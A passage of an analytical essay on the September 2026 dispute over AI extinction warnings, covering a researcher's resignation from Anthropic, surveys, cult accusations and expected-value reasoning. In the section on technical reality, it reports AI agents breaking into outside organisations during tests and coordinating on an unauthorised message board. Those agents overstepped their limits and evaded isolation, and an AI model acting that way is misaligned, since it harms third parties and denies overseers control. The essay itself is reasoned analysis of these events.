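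That goes too far, because AI may lead either to a lost race or to one country's supremacy, and a cautious forecaster should consider both. Lindsay is also much more confident than his argument allows when he puts the chance of AGI by 2041 at "approximately zero". He relies on the philosopher John Haugeland's remark that computers "don't give a damn", but chess programs don't care about winning either, and they still beat every human player. He argues more convincingly that someone still has to decide what a war is for and when to stop, so even a very capable AI might not give its owner the decisive advantage that Aschenbrenner expects.

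Whether the belief in AGI is at fault for making other concerns look small depends on the concern. Let *p* be the probability that a decisive technology is near, *V* the value of using it well, *q* the change that a programme makes to the chance of using it well, and *C* the programme's ordinary costs, such as money, emissions and neglected research. As with any precaution, the programme is worth having if

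*p* × *q* × *V* > *C*.

Suppose *p* is 50 per cent, *V* is $100 trillion and *C* is $100 billion. A programme that improves the chance of a good outcome by one percentage point is worth $500 billion, so its ordinary costs are small by comparison. This follows from the size of the stakes and would also be true of a programme to deflect an asteroid. But if the programme makes a good outcome one point less likely, it does $500 billion of damage on top of its costs. High stakes therefore strengthen objections to *q*, which include the warning about sabotage and most worries about safety and about who would command the project. Doubts about *p* also keep their full force, because raising the stakes does not make AGI any nearer.

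A believer is reasoning properly, then, if they set aside the cost of electricity but still listen to doubts about whether AGI is close and whether racing would help. Schmidt dismissed the harm to the climate but also argued against a Manhattan Project. The Commission did worse, because it assumed without offering evidence that AGI could be achieved and that a race was the right way to achieve it. Lindsay makes the opposite mistake when he sets *p* near zero, because he then doesn't have to answer any argument about safety.

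If *p* or *q* no longer holds, people also have to reconsider the objections they had set aside. In 1942 the army evicted farming families from the land at Oak Ridge, and anyone who believed that Germany might soon have a bomb could reasonably consider the families' loss small. Once there was no longer reason to believe this, the loss needed a new justification.

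## The "doomsday cult" dispute of September 2026

An argument from extreme stakes reached its largest audience so far on 8 September 2026, when the AI researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and a few months at Anthropic working on pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is out, in posts reproduced in *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026). According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), he also urged researchers at the laboratories to demand different conditions instead of carrying on because "it's happening anyway".

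Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, added that more senior employees were more concerned.

Within days Coxon's post had more than 100 million views. Mrinank Sharma's similar resignation from Anthropic in February had drawn about 1 million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, attributes the difference partly to public anger about data centres, which grew over the summer. He also suggests an "availability cascade", in which repetition makes a claim seem more plausible. Such a cascade can spread true and false warnings alike, so the larger audience is not evidence that Coxon knew more than Sharma.

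Politicians responded within about 48 hours. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development, and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty. President Trump dismissed the warnings as a hoax. Mathur (2026) recounts in *P(doom)* that an X account linked to the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, declared on 16 September that the United States "will NEVER be an effective altruist country".

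Fox News posted Shyam Sankar's interview the same day. The Palantir executive called effective altruism a doomsday cult and said it was the dominant culture of the AI laboratories and had prophesied the end of humanity since the early 2000s. Townhall (2026) reported that he contrasted its wish to "create a machine god" with the practical use of AI to create jobs. In an essay the same month, he accused the movement of trying to take control of AI from ordinary Americans. The Free Press Journal's *'Attempted Coup'* says he compared it to the sales pitch of Sam Bankman-Fried, who promised to give away his fortune to protect humanity and went to prison for stealing billions from his customers.

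### Earlier uses of the label

In June 2023, the investor Marc Andreessen had called belief in AI risk a cult in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay against regulation. He borrowed a distinction economists use to explain Prohibition, between "Baptists" who sincerely wanted to ban alcohol and "bootleggers" who expected to profit from the ban. He described the cult's members as Baptists, and AI executives who wanted rules that would keep out competitors as bootleggers. Later that year he published a manifesto that listed "existential risk" among the enemies of technology, according to La Nación's *Por qué los oligarcas tecnológicos están dispuestos a arriesgar el apocalipsis*.

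People who disagreed with Andreessen about regulation used similar language. During the first wave of alarm over ChatGPT, Fast Company's *Will AI wipe out humanity?* blamed the story of annihilation on effective altruism and rationalism, two movements with "slightly cultish tendencies". It argued that the story pushed out more level-headed discussion of AI's benefits and harms.

Dario Amodei, now a target of the charge, had himself complained in *The Adolescence of Technology* that some warnings about AI sounded like religion. The blogger Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found this "pretty rich" from the head of a company named Anthropic.

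### What accusers and accused stand to gain

In September 2026, opponents of regulation used the cult label to argue that Congress should ignore the warnings. Erickson, in *The Resurgent Doomers*, a conservative radio show, said a "utilitarian cult" was now running AI safety. He also said Anthropic wanted Washington to freeze its competitors before their free models caught up. These claims are compatible if, as in Andreessen's scheme, the believers and the profiteers are different people. But the second claim doesn't fit Coxon. A company trying to protect its lead would not want competitors to catch up, and in November he asked for a pause in developing the most advanced models so that they could, according to Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida* (2026).

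Other critics on the right looked into who was paying for AI safety. In *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned*, DataRepublican describes how influencers traced the funding of non-profits such as METR and kept finding effective altruists. This is unsurprising, since the movement openly funds this work. The funding is a reason to check METR's measurements, but it doesn't show that any are wrong.

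Critics on the left want more regulation of AI companies, aimed at the harms the companies already cause. The writer in Prospect argues that the industry has spent years promoting a myth of brilliant men whose creations nobody else can understand, and that talk of extinction reinforces it. The linguist Emily Bender complains there about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle", with insiders treated as authorities and their critics as token sceptics. She has a point, because knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone good at forecasting human extinction, though most of these critics aren't experts in such forecasts either.

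The philosopher Émile Torres, co-author of the TESCREAL paper, calls effective altruism "a dangerous cult" in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026) and warns that Anthropic's sale of shares to the public will bring the movement billions of dollars. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* argues that the philosophy gives rich people moral permission to seek more wealth and power, though it accepts that this isn't true of everyone in the movement.

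Newport blames a "technological salvation ideology", a term from the writer Adam Becker. He thinks leaders such as Altman and Amodei hope to summon a "digital deity" that will heal the world or destroy it. Unlike Sankar, he wants the companies to stop building their riskiest agents and suggests that Congress should act.

| Speaker | Position | Possible interest |
|---|---|---|
| Sankar | The fear is a cult's prophecy. | Palantir sells AI software, and a frightened public or a pause could hurt sales. |
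| Andreessen | Sincere cultists help firms that want protection from competitors. | His firm's AI investments could be worth more under light regulation. |
| Bender | Journalists trust industry insiders too readily. | Critics like her would gain influence. |
| Torres | Effective altruism is a cult, and share sales will enrich it. | The newsletter depends on paid subscriptions. |
| Newport | A belief in salvation drives reckless engineering. | A dramatic charge attracts readers. |
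| Coxon | AI could soon kill everyone. | He became famous, but a pause could reduce the value of his OpenAI shares. |
| Hubinger | The risk is above 10 per cent within a decade. | His employer may look powerful, but also unable to control its product. |

Everyone in the table has an interest in the position they take, so a reader who dismissed all interested parties would have nobody left to listen to. A speaker's interest matters most when he offers only his own authority as support, as Sankar did on Fox News and Hubinger did when he gave a number without a calculation.

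### Whether only a sect believes it

Sankar's claim about effective altruism has some basis. Amodei says he is not part of the movement, but his former roommate Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, one of its main charities. Karnofsky is married to Amodei's sister Daniela, a co-founder of Anthropic. Bankman-Fried was an early investor in Anthropic, according to The Standard's *Effective Altruism* (2026). Coxon spent his formative years among London rationalists, according to a Wall Street Journal article described in Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’*.

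Sankar gets the history wrong. Effective altruism took shape only in the late 2000s and early 2010s, and the earlier warnings came mainly from Yudkowsky and people around him. Sankar also treats the labs as having a single culture. Coxon, who worked at two of them, said OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". If he is right, doomsday belief does not dominate the best-known AI company.

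Surveys are a better test because they include researchers with no tie to the movement. AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who publish at leading machine learning conferences about the future of AI. Nolan reports that in its 2022 survey, the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. Of the roughly 4,300 researchers contacted, 738 replied, or 17 per cent. In late 2023 AI Impacts repeated the survey with researchers who had published in six conferences and journals. About 15 per cent of those contacted replied, 2,778 people in all, and the median was again 5 per cent.

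Because few researchers replied, worried ones may be overrepresented. But half of those who answered in 2022 put the risk at 5 per cent or more, so even if everyone who ignored the survey thought it was zero, about one in twelve of the researchers contacted would still rate it that high. AI Impacts chose the researchers for their publications, not their philosophy, though some may have taken the idea of this risk from writers such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

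The survey supports Hubinger less than it seems to. When asked specifically about people losing control of advanced AI, respondents gave a median of 10 per cent, which Nolan notes is close to Hubinger's estimate. But Hubinger was talking about the next ten years, and the survey set no deadline. The median was also higher than the one for extinction from AI by any cause, which makes little sense because losing control is only one of those causes. The answers look more like rough impressions than calculations.

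Geoffrey Hinton is the clearest individual counterexample to Sankar's claim, because he built his career on neural networks, not in effective altruism. On the BBC's Newsnight on 9 September, he called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable". Prospect notes that very few cognitive scientists share Hinton's suspicion that today's AI is conscious, so his judgement is not equally reliable on every question about machines. But his view shows that the fear extends beyond a sect, whether or not one defers to him.

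### Whether it has "no rooting in a technical reality"

Sankar also claims that the belief has no technical basis, which could be true even if he is wrong about who holds it. The best evidence against this claim comes from that summer. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised. About 700 joined the attack. Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported at the time.

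Newport thinks these incidents reveal a problem with one narrow type of system. The systems involved were AI agents, which are ordinary programs that prompt a language model for the next step, carry it out, feed the result back to the model and repeat. By his account, the agents in the hacking incidents also had hacking tools, a model without its usual safeguards, few limits on what they could do, and sometimes days to work without supervision. Programmers use agents without these features every day. He cites a scan in which OpenAI checked tens of millions of records of coding agents at work and found no severe incident.

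A standard rule in statistics is that if an event never happens in *n* independent trials, its true rate is probably below 3 ÷ *n*. For this result, with 10 million records, that limit is 3 in 10 million. This is reassuring about coding agents, provided the scan could recognise a severe incident, but it is weak evidence about more powerful agents that people leave alone for days. Newport himself thinks such agents will inevitably cause harm, though he doesn't believe they can become superintelligent.

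The incidents fall far short of showing that AI will kill everyone. METR thought the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to understand how the test scored them. They showed no sign of trying to harm people, and OpenAI contained them. Several further things would have to go wrong for AI to cause extinction. Suppose someone thinks four things would have to happen: agents act against their instructions (50 per cent likely), AI becomes far more capable than people (30 per cent, given the first), people can't regain control (30 per cent, given the first two), and everyone dies as a result (20 per cent, given all three). The chance of extinction is then 0.9 per cent. If the events of July make the first step certain and change nothing else, the chance rises to 1.8 per cent. The evidence could not have doubled this person's estimate if the fear had no technical basis, but the estimate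 is still far below Hubinger's.

On 13 November, Coxon offered another kind of evidence, a slide in Anthropic's presentation to investors that he said had been an important factor in his decision to leave. It charts improvements in pre-training efficiency on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. Coxon reads the curve as faster than exponential and thinks AI is close to automating such improvements. He accepted that the chart does not strictly imply an intelligence explosion.

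But the vertical axis has no numbers, and according to a footnote, the points rest on internal approximations and are only illustrative. Omar Khattab of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said this left the chart without content, while a former Anthropic employee called the footnote normal legal wording. The line also runs to October, the month after Coxon resigned, so he must have seen an earlier version or been thinking of the data behind it. He says he would like to discuss the actual figures but will respect his confidentiality agreement. Outsiders have to trust someone who says the evidence is alarming but can't show it to them, a position Jessica Taylor described in 2019.

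### What Coxon and the laboratories gave up

A person who says that AI might kill everyone may only be seeking attention. The claim is more credible if the person gives something up for it, because someone who didn't believe it would be less willing to do so. Coxon resigned before all of his Anthropic shares had vested. Ten weeks later the company raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering in history, and nearly all of its 5,300 employees are now millionaires, according to The Week's *Anthropic*.

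Coxon's sacrifice was real but incomplete, since he still owns shares in OpenAI. At Stanford University on 9 November, he called them "blood money" but said he was keeping them: "I like money, bro." The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that after people mocked him online, he promised to give the shares' whole value to AI safety organisations. That promise is weaker evidence than the resignation, because he made it under pressure and has not named the recipients.

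Coxon anticipated the charge of marketing, writing that the warnings were "not a marketing stunt" and that executives who sound sensible in the press express fear in private, according to Gizmodo. Amodei's 2022 memo to his staff partly supports him. In it, Amodei put the chance that AGI would destroy humanity or permanently stunt it at 20 to 30 per cent. The memo became public through court records, and Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes the Washington Post's account of it. Amodei has since spoken of a 25 per cent chance of a very bad outcome, so the memo shows a consistent belief and no greater fear in private. It is weaker evidence of his private views than a diary would be, because a chief executive also writes to motivate his employees.

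Some of Anthropic's investors seem to think the warnings are bad for business. 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of an article in The Information, describes a private meeting at which a director proposed a campaign about AI's benefits, such as the discovery of new drugs. Amodei turned down this more conventional marketing because he thought the issue was too grave. The company later made the danger part of its marketing, in a television advertisement during the World Cup that opened with bleak images, including a row of gravestones.

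After the summer's incidents, OpenAI also stopped part of its training for two weeks, according to its September post *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic halted some of its riskier training for several weeks. Pausing sets a company back in a race, so both evidently took the incidents seriously. But any business would want to fix software that had just broken into another company, even if it thought extinction was impossible. On 28 August OpenAI began training a model considerably more powerful than its best public one.

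The pauses are better evidence against Newport's later claim. *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* says the laboratories seem incapable of reform because they are ideologically committed to superintelligence. But they did change course when their agents caused trouble, though only briefly.

### Why sincerity doesn't answer the charge of cult

Sacrifices count against the theory that the warnings are marketing, but cult members make them too. Charles Laughead lost his job over Dorothy Martin's prophecy of a flood, and nobody doubts that he believed it. Suppose you initially consider three explanations for Coxon's warning equally likely: publicity, a cult's influence, and his own assessment of the evidence. Suppose you also think someone seeking publicity would have a 1 per cent chance of resigning and giving up valuable shares, while a cult member and an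 independent thinker would each have a 10 per cent chance. After he resigns, the probability of publicity falls from 33 to about 5 per cent. The other two rise to just under 48 per cent each, so his resignation doesn't help you decide between them.

Distinguishing those two requires looking at how the group treats dissent, outside ties and leaving. The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with Anthropic's culture. The company has screened recruits with a "culture interview", even for back-office jobs. A hiring manager texted an unsuccessful candidate that it was "a bit of an 'are you ready for the cult' interview". Staff jokingly call Amodei's twice-monthly talks "Dario Vision Quests", and an investor told The Information that Amodei was more like a religious leader than a chief executive.

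These details suggest that Anthropic selects people who share its outlook and that many of them admire its leader. But many companies interview for "culture", and members of high-demand groups seldom text outsiders jokes about being in a cult. The more worrying detail is that former employees would speak to the Post only anonymously because they feared retaliation. That is common when people talk about a former employer, but fear of reprisal for leaving is also on Lalich's list of cult characteristics.

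The public record of dissent favours Anthropic. Hubinger said under his own name, while working there, that the company had no plan for controlling superintelligence. Marks and another safety researcher, Joe Benton, publicly supported much of what Coxon had said. Coxon left, gave interviews and stood with protesters outside the company's headquarters on its first day of trading, 19 November. No published account describes Anthropic punishing any of them or telling colleagues to shun them. That is very unlike the Zizians, from whom Brennan knew of no defectors.

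Coxon's departure is less helpful to Anthropic in one respect, because he kept the belief. Religious movements often split when members decide the leaders have betrayed the cause, and he left a company that he thought understood the danger but was racing ahead anyway. At the November protest, where demonstrators wanted a ban on AI systems that build their successors by themselves, he told the news agency AFP that Anthropic "should refuse" to build them. People also leave ordinary companies and political parties for abandoning their principles, so this kind of split fits both explanations.

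By late November the label had moved from opponents of regulation to critics of Anthropic's wealth. d'Ancona (2026), in *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, contrasts the company's "pious claims" about preventing an apocalypse with a share sale that he thinks brings one closer. This is a charge of hypocrisy, which Anthropic could answer only through its conduct. At the launch of the sale, Amodei promised that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. Shareholders now have a financial reason to object to delays, so a long, voluntary one would be stronger evidence of his sincerity than anything he wrote before the company went public.
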